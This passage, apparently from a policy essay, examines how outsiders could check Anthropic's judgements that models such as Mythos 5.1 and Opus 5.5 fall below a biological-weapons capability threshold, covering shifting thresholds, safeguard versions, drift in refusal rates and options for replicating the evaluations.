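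Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold because the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only experts would catch. These are reasonable grounds, but the crop exercise suggests that it had, since generalists with the model nearly matched specialists. Anthropic doesn't state how well the generalists would have had to do for it to decide otherwise.

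Later judgements build on earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several of its weaknesses. Anthropic had found Mythos 5.1 only modestly better than Mythos 5. In June, it had called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If that decision was wrong, the later ones probably are too.

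Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has also changed. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors". In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to models that can stand in for scarce experts, a stricter test. In June the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". By that description, Mythos 5 might have met the old threshold.

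For Mythos 5.2, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found the model poor at judging which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher score would have changed the decision and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability. The question about the score is more urgent for a replicator.

### What an outsider could corroborate

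An outsider replicating an evaluation first needs access to the right model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. With the earlier Fable 5, a less capable model answered some biology questions, so an outsider's score could partly measure that model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update made this happen about 85% less often. The same test could therefore give different scores in July and September even though Fable 5 itself had not changed.

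Refusals also vary over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks model responses to a fixed set of biology prompts. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, so outsiders should record the date of every run. SecureBio avoids much of the problem by asking developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

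Readers should also check what an outside evaluator tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among those who tested the model before release. But METR (2026) looked at AI research, not biology, and did not try to verify whether the model stayed within any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR's involvement therefore adds no support to the CB-2 judgement.

| Evidence | What an outsider could do | Main obstacle |
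|---|---|---|
| Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | Have SecureBio rerun it in the same format | Getting the model without biology safeguards |
| Score on private weapons questions | Very little, unless Anthropic shows them to a trusted group | Nobody outside knows the construct |
| Experts' ratings | Recruit a second panel and use Anthropic's published scale | Few people are qualified, and their scenarios are dangerous |
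| Team exercises | Repeat them on a harmless problem, with some teams working without a model | Cost, and finding comparable teams |
| The judgement that the model is below CB-2 | Try to refute it by having generalists with the model match world-leading specialists | Anthropic hasn't said what result would be enough |

The team exercises look like the best place to start. The outsider could set a defensive or otherwise harmless problem that requires much of the same planning and judgement as a dangerous one, then publish the design and scores in full. A null result would not prove the CB-2 judgement, and a strong result would not show whether the skill carries over to weapons. Testing that directly would require producing a plan for a new weapon, which only a government or a similarly trusted body could safely examine.
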